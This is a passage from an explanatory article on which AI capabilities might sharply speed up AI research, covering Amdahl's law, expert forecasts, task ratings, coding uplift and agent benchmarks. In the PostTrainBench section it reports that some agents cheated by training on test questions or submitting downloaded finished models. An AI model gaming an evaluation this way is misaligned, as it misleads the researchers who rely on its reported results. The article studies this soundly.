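# Which AI capabilities would sharply speed up AI progress, and how to detect them early

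## What a bottleneck capability is

A bottleneck capability is an ability that AI systems lack, where gaining it would remove the main limit on the speed of AI progress. The idea matters because AI companies already use their own models to help build the next ones. Some forecasters think this help is modest because the models lack one skill, and that progress would speed up sharply once they had it. They disagree about which skill it is: doing research engineering without help, judging which experiments are worth running, working for weeks unsupervised, learning from little data, running cheaply enough to work in huge numbers, or designing and making chips. Others doubt that any single skill would be enough.

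### Where AI progress comes from

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A company trains a network by giving it examples and problems and adjusting the numbers to improve its answers. How well the network performs depends on computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms, and the research labour that goes into improving the other three.

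Training a model and running the finished model, called inference, both take a great deal of compute. Researchers also need compute to test ideas, called experiment compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. The compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

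Training data used to be mostly text from the internet. Companies now add synthetic data, as well as problems with checkable answers, which let a model learn from its own successful attempts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding.

Algorithms are methods such as network designs, training recipes, and ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. Progress in them is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that matching GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less training compute by 2026. They multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling either has the same effect. This is a simplification, since there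 is evidence that algorithmic gains are larger in very large training runs than in small ones.

Research labour is harder to count because it covers many jobs. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides it between two roles. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret surprising results, while research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and fix the bugs. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, divides the labour more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Writing code belongs mostly to the building phase.

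Once a model can do some of these tasks, it can speed up AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Those better systems then speed up further research. This feedback loop is fast for software improvements because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

### From one machine to partial automation

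The mathematician I. J. Good described the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, dates the final text to May 1964, and some later writers cite it under that year. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

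Cunningham and colleagues dispute the claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if a shortage of chips or data slows the work, the machine's successors can keep getting better without an explosion.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2023) raised a different objection in *AIs accelerating AI research*, that AI progress might speed up enormously before any system fit Good's description. In the popular version of Good's story, humans do all the research and progress is steady until a superintelligence takes over and years of progress shrink to days or weeks. Cotra found this too all-or-nothing. Language models in 2023 could not do AI research by themselves, but they could write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs. Some researchers were already giving them small jobs,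 and one put off coding for six hours when ChatGPT went down. In Cotra's account, each generation of models would take on harder tasks and so make the next generation easier to build.

When a model can do some tasks but not others, people still have to do the rest, and those tasks may determine how fast AI progresses. Good could ignore this problem because he considered a machine that beats people at everything, so no human task would hold up progress.

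### Three tests for a candidate

Three questions help sort candidate bottleneck capabilities. Does the lack of the skill limit AI progress now? Do improvements in the skill help with AI R&D itself? If AI gained the skill, how soon would something else limit progress?

AI systems lack many skills whose absence doesn't slow AI progress. Toner and colleagues give the example of operating a mouse and keyboard, which leading models did badly when their workshop met in July 2025. Someone who expects slow progress can read this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress can blame poor software tools that a company will soon fix. To help find what limits progress, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If twice the researchers would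 barely help, a skill that only adds research labour is not the bottleneck.

A useful capability does not necessarily speed up algorithmic progress. A model that was very good at discovering drugs would earn money, which would buy chips, but discovering drugs would not produce a better training algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The fast feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities. Its strength is the product of two factors: how much capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and how much faster researchers find better algorithms when capabilities rise. The loop's strength is therefore close to zero if either factor is.

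The question that is easiest to forget is what will limit progress next. Suppose AI becomes very good at tuning kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If the kernels already run at 50% of the chip's potential, tuning can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid until it is limited by the parts AI cannot improve.

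### Amdahl's law in numbers

A formula from computer science shows how quickly the next limit can bind. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share P of the work goes S times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/S)

If a research project takes 100 hours, 40 of them coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes 4 hours and the whole project takes 64. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. If coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours, a speed-up of about 1.67. Making coding ten times faster therefore achieves most of the possible gain. Coding is then about 6% of the remaining work, so speeding up almost any other part of the project would help more.

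| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Automating more tasks matters more than speeding up those already automated. Increasing the automated share from 80% to 95% raises the maximum overall speedup from 5x to 20x, which is why forecasters argue so much over the hardest tasks to automate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a snapshot of how the company's researchers use AI, predicts that the least automatable tasks will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

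But the law assumes that research always needs code, thinking and discussion in the same proportions. In practice, when code becomes easier to produce, researchers run extra checks, build tools they would otherwise have done without, or switch to methods that need a lot of code and little else. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and it rises as one input becomes better able to replace the other.

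Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a formula that reduces to Amdahl's law when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero. If coding is again 40% of the work and becomes ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.56 at an elasticity of zero, 1.9 at 0.5, 2.5 at 1, and 4.6 at 2. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

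Some evidence suggests that the elasticity is above zero. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding took half of their time before AI. With fixed proportions, code output could then at most have doubled, however fast coding became, because the other half of the work would have limited it. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers have shifted towards code-heavy work, unless much of the new code is padding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. But for ordinary software work, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) puts the elasticity between AI-written code and human review at 0.25, which is not far from fixed proportions. Both results could hold, because they concern different pairs of inputs and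 a script for one experiment probably needs less review than code that ships to customers.

The formula also treats the list of tasks as fixed. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. In that case, AI R&D could go very fast while people stayed central to it.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

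Labour uplift is how many times more work researchers get done with AI help than without it. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than before. The acceleration is usually much smaller than the uplift, because labour is only one input to progress.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates how much a gain in employee productivity would speed up AI progress. It assumes that research progress scales with labour to the power 0.55 and experiment compute to the power 0.45. If employees became four times as productive and compute stayed the same, research progress would be about 2.15 times as fast. The essay estimates that research drives only about two thirds of AI progress, and that bigger training runs, which higher productivity doesn't affect, drive the other third.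 AI progress as a whole would therefore be about 1.75 times as fast. To double it, employees would need to be about 5.3 times as productive.

In the coding example, a tenfold gain in coding speed gives an uplift of 1.56. By the same steps, that makes research progress about 1.28 times as fast and AI progress about 1.19 times as fast. The exponents are guesses, though. Redwood Research considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold uplift makes AI progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

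Uplift is hard to measure. Estimates of how long last week's work would have taken without AI come out high, partly because that work included things nobody would have bothered to do by hand. Redwood Research prefers to ask how much faster all the staff would have to work, with no AI help, for the company to be equally well off.

Speed-ups also differ in whether they repeat. If a new tool makes AI progress 1.5 times as fast and nothing else changes, what used to take a year takes eight months from then on. This is a one-off speed-up. In a sustained acceleration, the faster research produces models that speed up research again, and the next models do the same. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration "self-sustaining" if it needs no growth in human labour or compute from outside. Whether that happens depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is above 1 when the AI workforce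 grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

Public debate often uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. METR (2026) found people using the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, for feedback strong enough to make growth speed up, and for research that runs without humans. Removing a bottleneck guarantees only a one-off speed-up, which a company could truthfully announce as recursive self-improvement in the first and weakest sense.

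### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold the pace down even as AI takes over more of the research.

Research effort has diminishing returns for two reasons. First, ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required substantially more research labour over time. Second, extra researchers duplicate each other's work or struggle to divide a problem between them. An essay from Epoch AI suggests that if automation makes research effort abundant, the tools for dividing and coordinating research could become the scarce input.

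More intelligence only partly eases the limits that compute and data place on AI progress. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to hold progress back even with abundant AI labour. But they also thought AI could learn far more from the same compute by designing better experiments and running smaller ones, and that overall progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Practice on problems with checkable answers can fill the gap in coding and mathematics, but it may not in biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive real-world work.

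Hard-to-automate tasks limit how much automation can speed up AI progress, just as in Amdahl's law the part of a program that can't be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation overcomes this limit if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware, but nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

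Adding researchers, human or artificial, does not shorten every process. A large training run, for example, can still take three months or more. A company can keep improving a model after the main run, or find methods that reach the same level with less training. Chan and colleagues leave open how much either workaround can help.

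## How researchers look for bottleneck capabilities

The three tests above help only after someone has named a candidate capability, which requires predicting which missing skill will matter most before any AI system has it. Researchers have tried to do this by pooling expert judgement, listing the tasks that make up AI R&D, and building mathematical models of AI progress, but these methods often produce conflicting results.

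### Mapping which milestones depend on which

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to find early signs of a large change in AI. The name comes from the canaries that warned coal miners of bad air. The procedure starts from a chosen event, such as the arrival of AI that matches an average adult at economically useful work, and has three steps.

1. Researchers ask experts from several fields what current AI methods cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking people only about what they know at first hand. A machine-learning researcher can say where today's methods fail, but has no special knowledge of the whole route to human-level AI.
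2. The experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. They can draw separate graphs and merge them in a moderated discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.
3. The experts pick out the "canaries". These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or milestones that block the only path to something important.

A milestone that blocks the only path is very close to a bottleneck capability. Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on 25 interviews that Cremer had already held with computer scientists, neuroscientists and others, and found three canaries. One was the ability to form abstract, separable representations of an input, which they thought grammar and mathematical reasoning depended on. The others were flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that are not visible, such as other people's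 intentions.

However, Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without the group of experts that the second step calls for, and they describe their map as far from definitive. The milestones are also vague, and a milestone gives little warning if nobody can tell when it was reached. For example, language models have since become good at mathematics, but it would be hard to say when they acquired separable representations, or whether they have them in the map's sense. Splitting a vague milestone into parts changes the number of arrows, so it can change which milestones count as canaries. The arrows also don't show how soon one milestone will follow another, so the milestones after a canary could arrive too quickly for anyone to respond.

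### Asking researchers about their own work

A more direct approach is to ask AI researchers which parts of their job AI could take over. Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities this question for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. They described forming hypotheses, coding and debugging as vital, but said that forming hypotheses is quick while the other two are slow. All eight expected engineering to drive the automation of AI R&D over the next five years.

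The eight participants disagreed about how much AI would help with their work. Two thought that within five years AI agents would be turning plain-language descriptions into working experiments, which might automate half or more of their work. Two expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Five obstacles emerged from the interviews: reliability, open-ended planning, using long documents and codebases, deep reasoning, and novelty. One participant explained that reliability matters so much in research because, if an agent tests a new network design and reports failure, the researcher can't tell whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake.

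Owen also showed participants sample test tasks, such as replacing one component of a model with a more efficient version and measuring the result. One participant said that an AI able to do this would automate 60% of their time. Another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months. People who do the same kind of job can therefore give very different estimates of how much time one skill would save.

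Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a larger group in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. Seventeen of the 25 described a path on which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research.

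Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. One company researcher thought the key threshold was whether a model can judge its own answers, because human time would then no longer limit progress. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome.

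These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants were found through the interviewers' professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviews were open-ended, so a researcher who never mentioned compute may not have thought of it. The split between companies and universities could reflect what company staff see at work. Participants also suggested that believers tend to join the companies and that the companies want to impress investors.

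### Conditional forecasts

Interviewers learn which skills researchers consider important, but not how much a new skill would change their expectations. Conditional forecasts measure this. A forecaster estimates the chance that AI progress will speed up, then estimates it again assuming that AI has passed a particular test. If the estimate hardly changes, the forecaster doesn't regard passing the test as a sign that progress will speed up.

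METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting ("experts") and ten generalists with outstanding records in forecasting competitions ("superforecasters"). They estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would contain as much AI progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The pilot measured progress in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

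| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the 18% estimate to forecasters in general, but only the superforecasters gave it. Their odds rose by a factor of about 2.5. By Bayes' rule, which holds only approximately for medians, they treated success on month-long projects as roughly 2.5 times as likely if progress is about to triple as if it isn't. The experts' odds barely changed, perhaps because they thought such projects had little to do with acceleration or because they already expected AI to complete them.

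The pilot also tested other assumptions. Neither group thought it would mean much if AI beat humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research engineering tasks, because many expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. The pilot's experts thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were much more sceptical. That assumption changed the experts' forecasts most, but it would make a poor warning because AI could already do the research by then.

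A month-long project is longer than a RE-Bench task, but it is also more open-ended and requires more original ideas, so the forecasts can't show whether stamina, planning or originality is the bottleneck. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample is small.

Forecasters also have a poor record on near-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that closed in December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. People who misjudge when AI will gain a skill may still be right about what the skill would lead to, but nobody has been able to check that yet.

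### Rating the tasks one by one

Analysts can also break AI R&D into tasks and rate how much AI already does of each one. Epoch AI did this for the list of more than sixty tasks described earlier, splitting a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. Its scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. AI does large chunks of the task under close direction at 3, and completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises at 4.

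Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own work in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Its model Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude gave the rating. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. About 26% was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February, and none was at level 5.

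The low-rated tasks on such a list are natural candidates for the bottleneck, but a low rating doesn't prove that a task is holding back progress. Writing a summary memo might stay at level 2 for years without slowing anything, because AI researchers may not need memos. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research. Anthropic's ratings have another weakness, which is that Claude is judging its own contribution.

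A rating also leaves out how much the next improvement would help. For many tasks, better models make little difference at first, then a great deal, then little again once the task is nearly automated. The next model will help most with tasks in the middle stage. The value of AI's research judgement could rise more abruptly. When compute for experiments is scarce, AI's suggestions add little as long as people choose experiments better, but they could become very valuable as soon as AI chooses better than the best people.

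### Changing one number in a growth model

A growth model replaces some of this judgement with equations. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a model of how quickly AI might go from doing some human work to doing all of it. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone run a version of it with their own numbers.

Davidson divided software and hardware R&D into many tasks, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces a later model of the same kind. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks, which speeds up R&D and makes effective compute grow faster. A crucial number is the gap between the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do 20% of the tasks and that needed to train one that can do them all. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that AI would take about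 three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing 100%.

To find out which numbers matter, researchers use sensitivity analysis. They change one number, keep the rest fixed and run the model again. Take a much simpler model than Davidson's, in which the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold every year. The transition then takes four years. If the gap is only a factor of 100, it takes two. If both thresholds are ten times higher but the gap stays at 10,000, the transition starts a year later and still takes four years. The gap therefore affects how long the transition takes, while raising both thresholds together only delays it. In Davidson's model, progress also speeds up in the later years because AI is doing more of the research.

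Sensitivity analysis can show which parameters most affect a model's results, but not which skills are bottlenecks. For example, a wide gap means that some tasks are much harder for AI than others, but it doesn't show which ones. The size of the gap is also a guess, and the analysis can't find a bottleneck that the model's builder left out.

Changing one number at a time can also hide the value of a combination. Suppose two tasks each take up 40% of a project. By Amdahl's law, reducing either one to no time makes the project 1.67 times as fast. Reducing both makes it five times as fast, well above the 2.8 or so that comes from multiplying the two separate speedups.

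### Why the methods disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the interviewers asked different questions. Owen asked about the next five years and heard mostly about engineering. Forethought's interviewers asked researchers to imagine that AI had automated all of AI R&D, and heard that experiments would hold progress back. Both answers can be right, because what limits progress changes as AI improves.

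Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on engineering, 30 on choosing and interpreting experiments, and 10 on checking. The table shows how much faster the whole project goes if one part becomes twice as fast. It covers both today's hours and the hours after AI has made engineering 20 times faster, which cuts engineering to 3 hours.

| Part that becomes twice as fast | Speed-up of the project today | Speed-up once engineering takes 3 hours |
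|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 1.43 | 1.04 |
| Choosing and interpreting experiments | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Checking | 1.05 | 1.13 |

Engineering is the project's bottleneck today. Someone studying the project now would therefore see better judgement as a minor improvement, even though it becomes the most valuable one once engineering is fast.

Some limits are even harder to see in advance because most of the work behind them doesn't exist yet. If faster coding leads the team to produce three times as much work that needs checking, checking takes 30 hours instead of 10 and becomes as large a limit as judgement. Interviews and task lists from before the change would not have recorded those extra 20 hours.

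The two interview studies fit this pattern. In 2024, when researchers spent much of their time coding and debugging, Owen's participants talked mainly about engineering, and six of the eight doubted that AI would soon manage the sample tasks. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 AI was writing most of the code inside the companies that build it. Field and colleagues held their interviews between those dates, and most of their participants described coming up with research ideas as a separate problem from carrying them out. The groups were small and chosen differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a good reason to repeat such studies as models improve. Epoch AI names re-rating the tasks on its list as one of its next steps.

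## Automated coding and research engineering

Owen's interviewees expected engineering to drive the automation of AI R&D. The candidate capability is carrying out a whole experiment without human help, which is broader than writing good code on request. An AI with this capability could take a research idea, write the code, run the experiment, work out why it crashed and report a result.

### Why execution might be enough

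Anthropic argues that AI usually advances when researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Most of this is work on code. Inventions on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart.

If AI did the engineering, a researcher with fifty untested ideas could try them all and keep whatever worked, rather than guess which three deserve a month of work. Fast execution can therefore partly replace good judgement. Anthropic thinks acceleration would compound even if its models never learned to choose research directions well, because people who spent nearly all their time choosing directions could each steer far more work.

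It is doubtful that these speed-ups would compound. By Amdahl's law, automating the execution of experiments gives one large speed-up, after which better coding models have little left to accelerate. Progress keeps speeding up only if the faster research also produces models that can help choose which ideas to try, or that need less compute. Compute is also a limit, because a company can test fifty ideas in small experiments but not at the scale of its largest model.

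### From Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, contains the best-known version of the argument. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain automates coding first, then uses its AI coders to help automate the rest of research. The accompanying forecast assumed that superhuman coders would make algorithmic progress about 5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that superhuman AI researchers would make it about 25 times as fast.

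The project's later AI Futures Model turns the story into equations. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, a slightly weaker version of the superhuman coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the model, the number of experiments the company completes depends on both coding labour and experiment compute, and automated coding increases only the labour.

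A Superhuman AI Researcher also needs research taste, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment. Coding skill doesn't give an AI taste, so the link between the two milestones is indirect. Automated coding speeds up algorithmic progress, which makes the next AI systems more capable, and the model includes the assumption that taste improves along with other abilities. Once AI supplies both the coding and the taste, human work no longer limits the speed of the feedback loop.

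A fivefold speed-up looks high for coding alone. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 20 times faster. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, labour uplift is the square root of 20, or about 4.5. With Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour, research progress would be about 2.3 times as fast. If coding and other work must be done in fixed proportions, it would be 1.4 times as fast. To reach 5, the AI coders would also have to save compute, for example by designing smaller experiments or catching bugs before they ruin large runs.

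### Why the forecasters changed their yardstick

Until the summer of 2026, the project used METR's time horizon to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a given success rate. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain why they no longer favour this method.

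Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him so much. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will come faster than the last, and their answers lead to very different dates. Horizons are also getting harder to measure, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated.

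The new yardstick is coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows which of them matters most.

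| Estimates | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift is 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 instead of 2 | spring 2030 |

Varying the required uplift, the counterpart of the most troublesome number in the old method, now shifts the forecast date by only four months. Varying the estimate of today's uplift shifts it by one to two years, and nobody has measured today's uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR trial, as roughly a lower bound. At the high end, uplift reported in Anthropic staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Employees probably overestimate their gains, but a steady bias would distort the growth rate of uplift less than its level.

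The full model also lets the growth speed up as AI takes over the last coding tasks. Halstead thinks poor reasoning or misaligned behaviour could instead slow the trend by holding back otherwise capable AI coders.

Forecasts based on uplift, time horizon and company revenue gave similar dates, which the three forecasters find somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. In August, their median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They shortened their forecasts in November.

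### How much code AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The figure counts lines in finished products and is probably a little low, because the company can't trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools instead of people. By September, Claude was writing more than 90% of code contributions, according to company share-offering documents quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share at Google was about half in early 2026.

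However, the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. An engineer who dictates every function to an AI and checks each line may finish no sooner than before.

Output per engineer is closer to what matters. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise for the second quarter of 2026, and its share-offering documents later put the third quarter at more than 45 times the daily average for 2024. The two figures use different baselines, but that can't explain the jump, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Either output rose more than fivefold in one quarter or the company counted code or engineers differently.

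Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts it among the jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save anyone four years. Human review of the new code has become a bottleneck.

### Agents on research engineering tests

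RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, has seven tasks, such as making a program run faster. For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agents with 32 hours. At that time, agents found easy improvements quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

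*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a larger job, post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small raw model, one target test, internet access and ten hours on a single high-end chip. It gets no starter code or training data, so it has to find or make its own. The benchmark pairs each of four raw models with each of seven tests, covering subjects from mathematics to health advice, for a total of 28 combinations.

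In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a base model to write short programs. Claude collected about 200,000 examples and started training, but ran out of time 38% of the way through. It then cut the examples to 20,000, completed the training, fixed a missing file and trained again. The base model's score rose from 0% to 37% in a little over nine hours. This cost $4.62 in model fees plus up to $30 for the chip.

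Across all 28 combinations, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved a weighted average of 23.2%. The raw models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. But the raw models scored 18.1% when shown a few worked examples, with no further training, so some of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models how to format answers. Agents beat the developers on some narrow targets. One agent trained a model to 89% on a test of using software tools, where the official version scored 67%, though the official version also had to perform well on other tasks.

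Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or submitting a finished model they had downloaded. When Rank and colleagues caught a run doing this, they assigned it the raw model's score. A lab that left such agents unsupervised could mistake a contaminated result for progress and then build on it.

Scores have since risen. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four raw models, whose official version scores 44.8%. This score isn't comparable with the 23.2% average over all four, but it is much closer to the developers' level. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's coding tool and 7.7% with an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that improved results by organising the agent's work.

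Anthropic has compared Claude agents with experts on how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers a method closes. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents also had far more working hours than two people can fit into a week, so the comparison is better evidence about the price of research labour than about skill.

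### Developers at work

Tests like these supply a clear goal and a score. Real projects often don't, and the evidence from them is less favourable to AI.

In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen subset. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes the slowdown partly to inexperience with the tools. Those tools are now long out of date, but the developers' misjudgment is a good reason to distrust staff surveys.

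METR's follow-up trial found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. METR thinks the true figure was probably higher. Some developers refused to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, because they didn't want to work without it. Others now run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much they get done. METR considers this kind of trial unreliable for current tools.

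Code quality is a separate problem. SWE-bench, a standard test, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, and accepts any change that passes the project's automatic tests. Models went from a few percent to saturation in two years. METR reported in March 2026 that many of the changes that pass would not be merged into the software projects. Working code can still be hard to maintain or inconsistent with the rest of the project. Snorkel AI, a data company, scores agents on whether their work meets a senior engineer's standards. It finds that the best models it lists, including Claude Fable 5.1, still fail on more than 65% of tasks.

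It is unclear how much this matters for research. Ugly code is acceptable in a throwaway script, but a flaw in the software a company uses to train all its models could delay its work by months.

### What a rise in code output implies

In July 2026 Kwa also used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were getting done. With coding again at half of their time before AI, no help from AI on anything else, and an elasticity of 1 between coding and other work, labour uplift is the rise in code output raised to the power of coding's share of time:

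uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

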